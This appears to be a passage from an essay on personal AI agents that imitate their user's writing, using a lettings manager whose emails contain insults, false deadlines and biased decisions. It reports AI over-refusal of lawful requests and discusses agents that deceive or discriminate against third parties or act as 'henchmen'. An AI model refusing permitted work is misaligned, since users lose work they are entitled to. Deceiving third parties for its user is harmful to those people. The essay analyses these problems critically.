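The weakness of this view is that someone has to know what the user's duties are. Nearly everyone would agree that she must not lie about whether a repair is finished, but thoughtful people disagree about white lies, so an engineer who turns those duties into rules will end up writing down his own opinion of them. The view also doesn't cover habits that wrong nobody but that the user would hate to see her agent copy, such as agreeing to every request for free work.

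### Following what the user would endorse

Morewedge and colleagues distinguish between what people's behavior shows they prefer (revealed preferences) and what they rationally prefer (normative preferences). The two differ when people act hastily, from habit or for an immediate reward. Most smokers, for example, want to quit, and Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but then stream lowbrow ones. After researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, the users spent 22% less time on the site and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. On this view, an agent should copy the habits its user would stand by if she thought about them.

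An audit compared a Facebook algorithm trained on what people consumed in their newsfeeds, which takes little thought, with one trained on whom they added as friends, which takes more. The newsfeed-trained algorithm showed more bias against people outside the user's group. This suggests giving more weight to the deliberate parts of a record, such as an email the manager redrafted three times, than to replies she sent within a minute. That seems sensible for insults, but it would work badly for lies, since a lie such as an invented rival offer is usually deliberate and may be carefully worded.

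Morewedge and colleagues recommend using both a user's stated preferences and her behavior, and looking for places where the two differ. They warn that stated preferences can't replace behavior, because people often cannot explain their own choices. If the manager describes herself as "firm but polite" but 40 of her 100 replies to angry tenants contain insults, the developer has reason to ask her about the insults.

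Economists use the term "preference purification" for working out what people would have wanted if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose stable wishes are hidden by errors. There may be no such agent. The manager might want to sound blunter after a bad week than after a holiday, and neither preference would have to be the true one. The developer would then be replacing her reflection with a guess, and such guesses can be biased. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and a model then predicted their answers to a questionnaire about their values. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

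This objection is less serious for a personal agent than for an economist planning for a whole population, because the agent can ask its user and act on her answer. A bigger problem is that reflection doesn't make everyone decent. A landlord could think calmly for a week about his dislike of an ethnic group and still endorse it. The economist John Harsanyi saw this problem in his own theory. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones, meaning those she would have with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He argued that some true preferences should not count either.

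### Leaving some preferences out

Harsanyi, a utilitarian, defined the good of society by how well it satisfied people's preferences, but he excluded clearly antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian concern for other people rests on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person's other preferences still count. Likewise, an agent serves the manager because her interests matter, which gives it no reason to help her humiliate a tenant.

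Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, compares two places to put such a filter. An output filter removes certain options, regardless of the preferences behind them, while an input filter excludes certain preferences from the calculation. Goodin prefers input filters, partly because a bad preference that stays in the calculation can still affect the choice among the remaining options. If an agent has learned the manager's aversion to group B, a filter that blocks every email containing a slur would not stop it from writing to group B applicants courteously, offering them the last viewing of the day and recommending someone else. An input filter would prevent this, but it requires knowing why she made her choices, and most records don't include her reasons.

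The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin showed how hard it can be to find those reasons. In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books about race and law school admissions, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about the goods or opportunities a person wants to enjoy himself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. If policymakers count external preferences, a person's chances depend partly on how highly others think of him. This happens even when the preferences are kind. For example, if people who never swim support a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's wish is counted twice.

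Dworkin added that the two kinds are often impossible to separate. A white student's wish for white classmates looks personal, but it often depends on contempt for black people. The lettings manager's choices could reflect the same mixture. Suppose that, judging only by rent and care of the flat, she would score an applicant from group A at 8 and one from group B at 10. Her dislike of group B lowers the second score by 4, to 6, so she chooses the first applicant. An agent that sees only her choice can't tell whether the second applicant was a worse prospect or a better one whom she marked down.

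Dworkin's rule would exclude too much for a personal agent. The manager's wish to do her sister a favor is an external preference, and an agent that ignored it would be useless to her. Dworkin was discussing how institutions justify policies to citizens whom they must treat as equals, whereas a personal agent is supposed to take its user's side. He also allowed "ideal" arguments, such as the argument that a more equal society is more just, but a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that these sounded like external preferences too. Dworkin's essay treats them as independent of anyone's preferences, but the distinction is hard to draw. Harsanyi's shorter list suits an agent better, although he was also writing about society as a whole.

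The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to learn what people value by observing their choices, and some of those people will behave badly. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he accepts that a robot needs a way to filter out values incompatible with the general welfare, but he worries that any list fixed in advance would reflect one culture. He suggests a test adapted from Kant, under which giving other people's well-being negligible or negative weight is not self-consistent, because if everyone did so, nobody would get much of what they wanted.

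The test catches spite, but it also seems to catch indifference, and people are fairly indifferent to most of the strangers they buy from and sell to. It gives no clear answer about white lies, which people often tell to someone they care about a good deal. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell still counts the preferences of evil individuals among the open questions.

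His talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* gives an example that is easier to apply. A passport official takes bribes so that he can send his children to school. A robot that observes him can learn that he wants his children educated, and help with that, without learning to steal. Similarly, the manager's false deadlines may show only that she wants flats let by the end of the month. Her agent can help by advertising them sooner and chasing references faster.

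### How far an agent may take its user's side

Separating the goal from the method also helps show what partiality permits. A personal agent is partial by design, and if it gets the manager a cheaper plumber, someone else may have to wait for that plumber. *Dignified Morality*, an essay on Dworkin's ethics, describes how he distinguished between harm through competition, unintended harm and deliberate harm. When twelve people want a flat and one gets it, the other eleven lose out through competition, and the agent that helped the winner has not wronged them. But Dworkin thought it wrong to harm people deliberately by taking their property without their consent. An agent that lies to get a deposit comes close to this, because the applicant consented to something other than what was on offer.

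So the agent may press for a quick answer, keep the owner's lowest acceptable rent to itself and stop negotiating once its user has what she wants. None of these depends on anyone believing something false. The agent may be partial in whose goals it serves, but the user's duties to other people still limit how it pursues them.

Some roles also limit whose interests the agent may favor. The flats the manager handles belong to other people, so she can't choose a tenant as a personal favor. An agent that learns from both her private life and her work would need to know whether it is acting for her privately or as a manager.

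### From the four views to a procedure

A developer, or the agent itself, can combine the four views by asking a set of questions about each habit in order and stopping at the first "yes".

1. Would the act clearly wrong a third party through insult, deception or discrimination? If so, do not copy it.
2. Does the user benefit only because someone else suffers or loses standing? If so, do not copy it.
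3. Does the act depend on a relationship, custom or fact that the agent cannot confirm? If so, ask the user.
4. Do conscientious people disagree about whether it is wrong, or might the user disown it? If so, ask the user.
5. If every answer so far is "no", copy the habit.

The agent should rule out clearly wrong habits before asking the user about the rest, because she can't waive a third party's claims. If the agent asked her first, she could authorize it to lie. Her answers also count only within what the law and the model's developer allow. If she doesn't answer, the agent should leave the habit out, since she can add a white lie to a draft much more easily than she can withdraw one already sent.

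Users may express better preferences when asked than their past behavior shows. Goodin describes reports that Thai villagers voted on public works substantially differently from how they had said they would, as their concern for the community grew during discussion. Someone who bluffs without thinking may also hesitate to approve bluffing as a rule for her agent. She may give a respectable answer that she doesn't mean, but her agent will then behave slightly better than she does.

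The next table applies the views and the procedure to eight habits. "Duties" means the view that the agent inherits its user's obligations, and "exclusion" means the view that hostile preferences should not count.

| Habit | What she would do, within the law | Duties | What she would endorse | Exclusion | Result of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | Copy | Copy | Copy if she stands by it | Copy | Copy |
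| Swearing among friends | Copy | Copy if the friend accepts it | Probably copy | Copy | Copy if the friend swears back, otherwise ask |
| Dialect | Copy | Copy | Probably copy | Copy | Copy |
| White lie | Copy | Disputed | Depends on her | Copy | Ask |
| Bargaining bluff | Copy if legal | Disputed | Depends on her | Copy | Ask |
| False deadline | Copy if legal | Do not copy | Depends on her | Copy | Do not copy |
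| Favoring friends | Copy if legal | Depends on her role | Probably copy | Harsanyi would copy, Dworkin would discount it | Copy in private life, ask at work |
| Rejecting applicants by ethnicity | Do not copy where illegal | Do not copy | Depends on her | Do not copy | Do not copy |

The views disagree most about the false deadline. The manager tells an applicant that the flat will go to someone else unless the deposit arrives by five, but there is no one else. She has no ill will toward the applicant and only wants to let the flat, so a filter for malice would not catch the lie. On reflection, she might well defend it as part of the business. Only the view based on her duties reliably rules it out. All 40 false statements in her record were made to gain an advantage, so a developer who removed only hostile material might leave them all in place.

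Goodin's argument could persuade the manager herself. He notes that much of morality consists of people giving up what they could gain at others' expense, on condition that others do the same. She would not want her suppliers' agents giving her false deadlines, and if all agents did it, nobody would believe real deadlines either.

A *bargaining bluff* is harder to judge. Suppose the owner will pay up to £1,000 for a repair, and the manager tells an experienced contractor that she can't go above £900. Defenders of bluffing would say that both sides know the custom and neither takes such statements literally. Under the definition in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the bluff is a false factual claim and so a breach of candor, but the agent must also keep the £1,000 limit confidential. It can meet both duties by saying "My offer is £900", which is true and doesn't reveal the limit. It can say this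 until the manager has answered its question. Applicants looking for a home have probably never agreed to any such custom, so the agent should not bluff with them at all.

The manager may truthfully tell her aunt that she has been thinking of her all week, but the same remark can become a white lie when the agent copies it, much as copying made the support staff's escalation message false. If the manager wants the agent to praise a scarf she dislikes, people who take honesty seriously will disagree about whether that wrongs the aunt. The agent can avoid the question by thanking the aunt for her kindness instead.

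Whether the agent may copy a user's *swearing* depends on the recipient, and the agent can often tell from past messages who accepts it. A friend who has answered in the same terms for years has accepted it from the user, but the agent should not assume that a new colleague has. The friend's acceptance may not cover messages the user never reads, so the case for copying is stronger when she reviews the drafts. The agent can copy *dialect* without anyone's permission, but many people write differently to different readers, so it should follow how the user writes to that recipient rather than her average. It can also copy *bluntness* such as "The plumber comes Tuesday. Please be in." because this wrongs nobody, even if some tenants would like a warmer tone.

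*Favoring friends* and *rejecting applicants by ethnicity* can both look like a preference for certain company. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the manager would still favor the person if they belonged to another group. She would presumably still help a friend from group B move house. If she says she gets along better with tenants from group A, her preference resembles that of Dworkin's white student, and it may depend on a low opinion of everyone else. When a friend applies for a flat, the agent should ask whether the owner has agreed to any preference, since the manager can't grant that permission herself.

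All but one of the views in the table would normally rule out ethnic discrimination, but some would do so less reliably than others. An agent bound only by law would discriminate wherever the law allowed it. One that followed its user's considered wishes would discriminate if the user had thought about it and remained prejudiced. The other two views don't depend on the law or the user's conscience.

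### The cost of filtering too much

An agent that copies too little also does harm, mostly to its user. A filter that removed everything harsh from the manager's record would discard her 200 blunt emails along with the 60 insults, so more than three-quarters of what it removed would be legitimate examples of her style. Her agent would then write more politely and less directly than she does, and tenants who need a plain answer might not get one. Users who write in a dialect could lose more, because automatic classifiers sometimes mistake dialect for rudeness.

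Standards of politeness also differ between cultures. In some families, everyone understands "we'll see" as a polite way to decline an invitation. A filter built by people who refuse outright might treat it as deceptive, while one built by people who soften every refusal might treat a plain "no" as rude. Either filter would impose its makers' manners on users who had done nothing wrong, and with millions of users it could slowly make their correspondence more alike.

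Yun and colleagues found some evidence that people notice this. In their study, 20 participants judged a model's attempts to answer as they would. They accepted the imitation most readily when it matched how strongly they would have put something, and objected when it missed cultural nuance or fell back on stock characters. The sample was small, and because participants were judging imitations of themselves, the study can't show how recipients would have reacted. Still, it suggests that an agent that always tones down its user's language will seem wrong to her even when it gets her opinions right.

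The underlying objection is that the values will favor people like whoever chooses them. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answered a version of this objection by saying that nobody he knew in the field expected to install a single universal set of human values in a machine. In his approach, the machine learns each person's preferences instead. This answers the objection better for matters of style than for wrongs, because a system that declines to copy discrimination is applying a standard its user may not share.

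A better reply is that the procedure rules out very little. It protects third parties from insult, deception and discrimination, and leaves length, warmth, formality, dialect and directness to the user. Whether a phrase is an insult or a lie depends on how the people concerned understand it, so "we'll see" deceives nobody in a family that knows what it means. When the user and the recipient come from different cultures, the recipient's understanding should carry more weight, because the recipient is the one the message could hurt or mislead. The agent should not make the same allowance for a custom of refusing tenants from one ethnic group, because the rejected applicants have not accepted it.

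This leaves disagreements, particularly over white lies and bluffing, and the agent asks the user about those. A user who faces a question with every email will soon approve everything, and blanket approval let Muse give out Matt Robb's address. The agent should therefore ask about a habit once, name the people it concerns and show a sample sentence. The manager can answer "May I tell contractors that £900 is your limit when it isn't?" in a few seconds, and she will know what she has agreed to.

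## What the law and AI developers require of an agent acting for someone

The lettings manager is an agent herself, since she rents out flats on behalf of their owners. Settled legal rules define what she owes the owners and applicants. Those rules still bind her when she hands part of the work to an AI agent, which isn't bound by them because it is not a person in law.

### What a human agent owes

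An agency relationship starts when the owner agrees that the manager will act for him and under his control, and she agrees to do it. From then on, loyalty requires her to act for his benefit in everything she does in that role. *AI Agents and the Law* illustrates this with an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. She may not charge the full $10,000 and keep the difference. With AI agents, the company that supplies the software may be the one with divided loyalties. A shopping agent that finds an item at both $425 and $450 might choose the $450 one because the software company has a deal with that seller.

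Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. An applicant needs to know whom the manager acts for, to decide whether to deal with them and to know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The paper argues that computer scientists have neglected this part of agency because they usually consider only the agent and its user.

An agent has to obey only lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this limit on loyalty in detail. If an owner told the manager to turn away everyone from group B, she would have no duty to comply, and a promise to comply would be unenforceable. If she complied anyway, his order would not protect her from liability.

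Judges developed these rules for agents whom a court can punish. The risk of losing money or even going to prison gives the manager her own reasons to refuse, but her software doesn't face that risk.

### Who is liable when the agent is software

The law currently places duties on people and companies, not on AI systems. O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that, under current law, saying AI systems should follow the law is like saying cows should. A third party injured by an agent therefore has to look for a person or company behind it to hold responsible.

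*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes the main forms of liability under American law. The user could be liable for negligent selection if she chose the agent without reasonable checks, or for negligent supervision if she failed to watch what it did. She could also be vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee who does wrong in the course of the job. The companies that built the agent could face product liability for a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. Product liability is usually strict, meaning that a company can be liable even if it was careful.

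The argument for holding the provider liable is that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Most users can't detect or repair a defect in an agent. But providers can't foresee everything their customers will do with an agent, and may not want to accept a risk they can't estimate. Gabison and Xian suggest that users and providers divide the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable by default. Such a contract would settle how the two split the cost, but an applicant harmed by the agent wouldn't be a party to it and would still need someone to sue.

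Copied misconduct makes it harder to choose between blaming the user and blaming the provider. The manager could foresee the fault more easily than most users, since she can read her own emails to see how she treats people. The provider decided whether the system would screen those emails before learning from them. A court could reasonably blame either or both.

Vicarious liability is also hard to apply because an employer is liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, so a court would first have to find that the software's behavior was one. Many wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reply that an intention may largely be a disposition to do what advances a goal and avoid what hinders it, which an observer could look for in an AI system without deciding whether it has feelings. This test is hard to apply to a copied lie. An agent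 might write "someone else has offered the full rent" as part of a plan to hurry the applicant, or only because the manager often writes that in emails at that point.

Scholars also disagree about whether liability would make agents behave better. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, thought rules adapted from employers' and corporate liability would give private companies enough incentive. Others pointed out that companies buy insurance against liability. Liability then improves conduct only if insurers can price the risk or reduce it, and insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved security much. It may also be unfair to hold a user fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out her innocent command.

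One proposal from that discussion would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury at a higher rate than all the people and AI systems doing the same kind of work, taken together. This compares the agent with others in its field rather than with its user. An agent that wronged applicants half as often as the manager does could still fail this test if other lettings agents rarely wronged anyone.

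### Discrimination and the Workday case

The Fair Housing Act in the United States and the Equality Act in Britain both forbid landlords and lettings agents from turning people away because of their race. The leading American lawsuit about software that screens applicants concerns jobs, but its reasoning could matter for other kinds of selection.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of human resources software, in 2023. He and three other applicants say that its screening tools disadvantaged them and many others because of race, sex, age or disability. Workday answered that it was not their employer, but an employer's agent can count as an "employer" under the federal discrimination statutes, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because the applicants had plausibly described Workday as the employers' agent. According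 to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, her reasoning relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided, since customers seemed to have handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The argument does not require software to have legal duties, because the alleged agent is the company.

The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*. A practice has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to. This matters for agents that learn by imitation, because they can copy a bias without anyone intending it. In their request for class status, the applicants contend that Workday's tools rely on historical hiring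 data and apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. A similar claim against the lettings manager would start from her approval rates of 60% and 40%, and she would then have to explain the gap.

The case moved on several fronts in 2026:

- On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. Workday's liability therefore doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable.
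- Workday had argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin allowed the claims, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- In September, the applicants asked for class status on their claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination, as Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reported.
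- On November 10, Workday opposed that request. It also asked Lin to undo the provisional group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She is due to hear arguments on class status in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. Workday says the tools' assessments are based only on qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. It also argues that the applicants can't show the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

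That last argument would be stronger for personal agents. Each one learns from a different record, so applicants rejected by a thousand managers' agents might have little in common to prove. An applicant might have to bring a case alone, and would probably see only her own rejection. It is also hard to say that "the customer decides" if a manager's agent ranks the applicants and she always accepts the ranking.

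### False statements and abusive messages

Under American contract law, a person who entered a contract in reliance on a material misrepresentation can usually cancel it, even if the other side did not mean to deceive. An applicant who signed because an agent invented a rival offer might therefore be able to cancel without proving anything about the agent's intentions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a related rule that would let a person cancel a disadvantageous contract if they were drawn into it by an AI agent willing to break the law for its user.

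*AI Agents and the Law* mentions a chatbot that offered a lower airfare than the airline's policy allowed. A Canadian tribunal held the airline, Air Canada, liable for what the chatbot had told the customer. The lettings manager's case would be worse, because her record contains the same lie in her own words.

A single abusive message is harder to bring under the law unless it contains a threat, which can be a crime by itself. In a hypothetical case from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, an AI agent makes fake sexual images of a 16-year-old and threatens to send them to people he knows unless he hands over most of his cryptocurrency. That is extortion, among other crimes. But a single email calling a tenant an idiot is usually lawful, because harassment laws generally require repeated conduct or a threat. Discrimination law may also apply if the abuse concerns someone's race or another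 protected trait.

An agent makes it easy to repeat an insult. The manager might insult a tenant once and then avoid him for a month. An agent that has learned to answer angry emails with contempt could insult the same tenant six times in a weekend, which would look much more like harassment than a single insult.

### Agents that refuse unlawful acts

Lawsuits come after the harm, but O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want designers to prevent some of it by building *law-following AI*. These agents would be loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. The opposite is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

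The proposal would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. The argument is that an agent that can understand a rule and adjust its behavior can reasonably be required to do so. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be sensible to require it to. Without such duties, people could hand work to agents that owed less to third parties than a human employee would.

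O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues most want AI agents to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest when the agents do the work of government officials, and they are unsure when to require it elsewhere. Their case is therefore less certain for a private person's email agent.

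Refusing unlawful orders would also not be enough to stop copied misconduct, because the manager never orders her agent to disfavor group B. The workshop's broader definition includes unlawful means to a lawful end, such as discriminating when filling a flat. But the agent would first have to notice that its own decisions disfavor group B.

**Unclear law.** An agent can't always tell what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but an eccentric reading would be disruptive if many agents applied it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues find more appealing. The agent would have to ignore improper influences on the court, such as the chance of hiding evidence from the judge. But some legal questions, probably including disputes over the wording of an email to a tenant, rarely reach a court. Laws also differ between countries,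 so an email that is lawful where the user lives may be unlawful where the recipient does. Telling the agent to follow the law's spirit wouldn't solve this, because the agent would then have to make the kind of value judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to leave to legislatures and courts.

An agent can follow the law too strictly. Legislators write many rules without expecting anyone to enforce them completely, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. An agent that never took a legal risk might refuse to send a firm letter about unpaid rent because one phrase could conceivably break a rule. Trying to follow the law could also lead an agent to discriminate. Workshop participants imagined an agent that had learned that men commit more violent crime and so refused requests from men that it would accept from women.

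**Unjust law.** If a government required landlords to reject applicants from an ethnic group, a landlord's agent that strictly followed the law would reject them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) accepts that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful, and treats obeying the law as necessary but not sufficient. That works where the law permits too much, because the agent can hold itself to a higher standard, but where the law commands a wrong, the agent has to break either the law or that standard. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

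**Loss of loyalty.** Every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a user who would like to ignore that limit, so some customers will prefer henchmen, agents that obey them even when the law forbids it, if they can buy them. Many wouldn't ask for a crime outright. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues quote earlier research which found that people tend to name the result they want and choose to ignore how the delegate gets it. An instruction like "Write to them the way I would" could easily let a user get misconduct without asking for it.

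A human agent would not owe the user unlawful help either, so the objection is weaker than it first seems. Mistaken refusals are a better reason to complain. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, correctly refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the rules but complied with only 71% to 85% of those that did not. Newer models may do better, but a user whose agent refused to write even one lawful letter in ten would have reason to call it disloyal.

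### What developers ask of their models

AI companies already train their models to meet standards beyond the law. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, they have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A harmless model is not offensive or discriminatory, either openly or by implication. In theory, the harmlessness standard rules out the manager's insults and her treatment of group B, even where both are lawful.

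The standard of honesty fits personal agents less well. In the paper's definition, a model should give accurate information and express suitable uncertainty "without misleading the user". That wording suits a chatbot, which talks only to its user. A personal agent could be entirely honest with the manager and still tell an applicant about a rival offer that doesn't exist. The paper proposes extending honesty and harmlessness to include disclosure to third parties, and adding loyalty to the user as a standard.

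Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are the companies' published statements of how their models should behave. Companies revise such documents, so anyone building an agent on one of these models should check whether the current version's rules on honesty and consideration protect people other than the user, and whether it covers habits learned from the user's records. A rule about instructions may not cover those habits, because an old email is an example of what the user once wrote, not an instruction. If the system places 40 such emails in the prompt and asks for a reply in the same style, the model has to infer whether any lies in them are part of the request.

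A published standard also governs only what the developer trained the model to do. Someone with the hardware and skill can avoid these restraints by running a model that has not had this training. An honest user may weaken them by accident, since even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more willing to fulfill bad requests.

Standards stricter than the law also raise the question of who should set them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues prefer legal limits to a company's own values, because legislatures have more legitimacy and courts can settle disputes about what a law means. They cite Google's trouble in early 2024, when its Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. But they don't claim that the law should be the only limit, and the law alone would restrict a personal agent very little.

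### Misconduct that is lawful

Most of the manager's 60 insults would probably have no legal consequences, because most recipients got only one and it contained no threat. Her 40 false statements are more likely to have legal consequences, though many would still have none. Suppose she tells a tenant that nobody else in the building has complained about damp, when three people have. He believes her and stops writing. He hasn't signed a contract that he could cancel because of the lie, and he may never learn that she lied. She may still have a duty to repair the damp, but that duty would be the same if she had told him the truth.

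An agent that followed every law could send that email to each tenant who complained. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a reason other than the law, such as the recipients' moral claims. The model's training might prevent this, depending on how well its standard of honesty covers people other than the user and how much of that training survives once the agent has learned to write like her.

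## Finding and treating rude or deceptive messages

A developer who doesn't want to depend on the model's training can search the record for misconduct before the agent learns from it. Discrimination mostly shows across many decisions, but an insult or a lie is in a particular message, which the developer can find and deal with. With 2,000 emails to search, the developer will want a program to read them first.

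### How programs recognize rudeness

A *toxicity classifier* is a model trained on comments that people have rated as abusive or harmless. It gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags messages that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Politeness classifiers work similarly but estimate how courteous a message will seem, mostly from surface features such as thanks and apologies. The ratings behind such tools usually come from strangers. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) describes a well-known set of 196,384 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by about 11 people.

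To use a *language-model judge*, the developer describes the offense in ordinary words and asks a general model whether a message fits the description. Unlike a classifier, the model needs no special training. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this method. They showed Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat an exchange, asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, and counted the exchange as toxic if the model gave "no" a probability of at least 50%. Their best versions reached an average F1 score of 90.3%, where F1 combines the share of toxic messages caught with the share of flags that are right. Two commercial services, from OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw, reached 74.5% and 70%.

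Both services did worst on replies that ignore another person's distress. OpenAI's caught 37% of them and Jigsaw's 20%. An email that brushes off a frightened tenant may contain no rude words, so a developer could easily miss emails like it in the manager's record. Half the messages in these tests were toxic, compared with 3% of her emails, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong on her record than in the tests.

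Chen and Yu's classifier beat 12 language models at finding personal attacks, aggression and toxicity in the Wikipedia comments, and cost much less to run. It classifies each comment partly by comparing it with the most similar comments. This might work well on a personal record, since one person's insults often resemble each other. But it doesn't use the rest of the conversation in which a comment appeared.

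### Reading the thread and the relationship

Some messages are rude only in context. "Great work, as always" is usually praise, but it is an insult to a contractor who has just flooded the kitchen. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language-model moderators had trouble with implied offense. The best models now do much better on part of this problem.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) tested models on a Chinese television drama about rival consorts at court. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on conceiving within a few days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child isn't his. The researchers turned an expert's commentary on such lines into 1,592 questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sorted lines into genuine politeness, mock politeness and open rudeness with 89.6% accuracy. It scored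 only 58.4% when it had to describe how each listener would react, although the recipient's reaction matters more when the insult is in an email.

The scores may also overstate some models' ability, because the drama is famous and their training data may include commentary on it, which they won't have for the manager's tenants. When the researchers changed the characters' names, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%.

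Adding the full scene to the prompt raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for Google's Gemma-4-31B and by 6.5 for a small model the researchers trained on the task. It lowered the small model's accuracy by 3.3 points before that training, so context helps only if the model can use it. Adding a textbook definition of mock politeness lowered accuracy for all three models by 4.6 to 15.8 points. For email, these results suggest giving a capable judge the earlier messages in the thread, and testing any added explanation of politeness before relying on it.

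The judge should also see how the recipient replied. A friend who answers an insult with a worse one has probably taken it as a joke. Silence is much weaker evidence, particularly from a tenant who needs the manager's goodwill to get a boiler repaired. People also differ in what offends them. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated individual sensitivities from people's ratings of chatbot answers and found that these sensitivities varied widely across kinds of toxic language. Their profiles describe the person using the chatbot, but an email agent would need to know the recipient's sensitivities, and it often has only a few replies from which to estimate them.

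### Dialect and reclaimed words

Classifiers' mistakes also affect some users more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Human raters contributed to the problem. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

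The problem persists in tools still available. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a popular open classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and their average insult score was 2.7 times as high. No useful threshold removed the difference. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real abuse. He also tested only one older model.

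*Reclaimed words* are former slurs that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from the relevant communities to judge 300 posts, each containing one of three such words. The annotators said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. The study compared the share who would report each post with its score from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity service. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so the scores fit the judgments about outsiders much better. The service also gave a score of at least 0.7 to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is a slur elsewhere.

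The developer of a personal agent knows whose record it is and can find out who received each message, whereas a platform often doesn't know who wrote a post. This should help, but it won't settle every case. Even within each community, annotators agreed little about whether a use was derogatory. The best agreement score was 0.33, on a scale where 0.8 counts as high. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, but because even these few similar people disagreed, a single correct list of acceptable uses seems unlikely.

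Language-model judges also have trouble with reclaimed language. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same posts to four general models and four built for moderation. None reliably agreed with the community's judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A developer who adds "this user and her friends use this word affectionately" to the prompt should therefore check that the flags change, because the explanations may improve while the flags stay the same.

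Ordinary slang can cause false flags too. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 sentences of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. One toxicity classifier flagged 7.8% of them and another flagged 31.2%. Expressions such as "throw shade" could get toxicity scores as high as those of reclaimed slurs.

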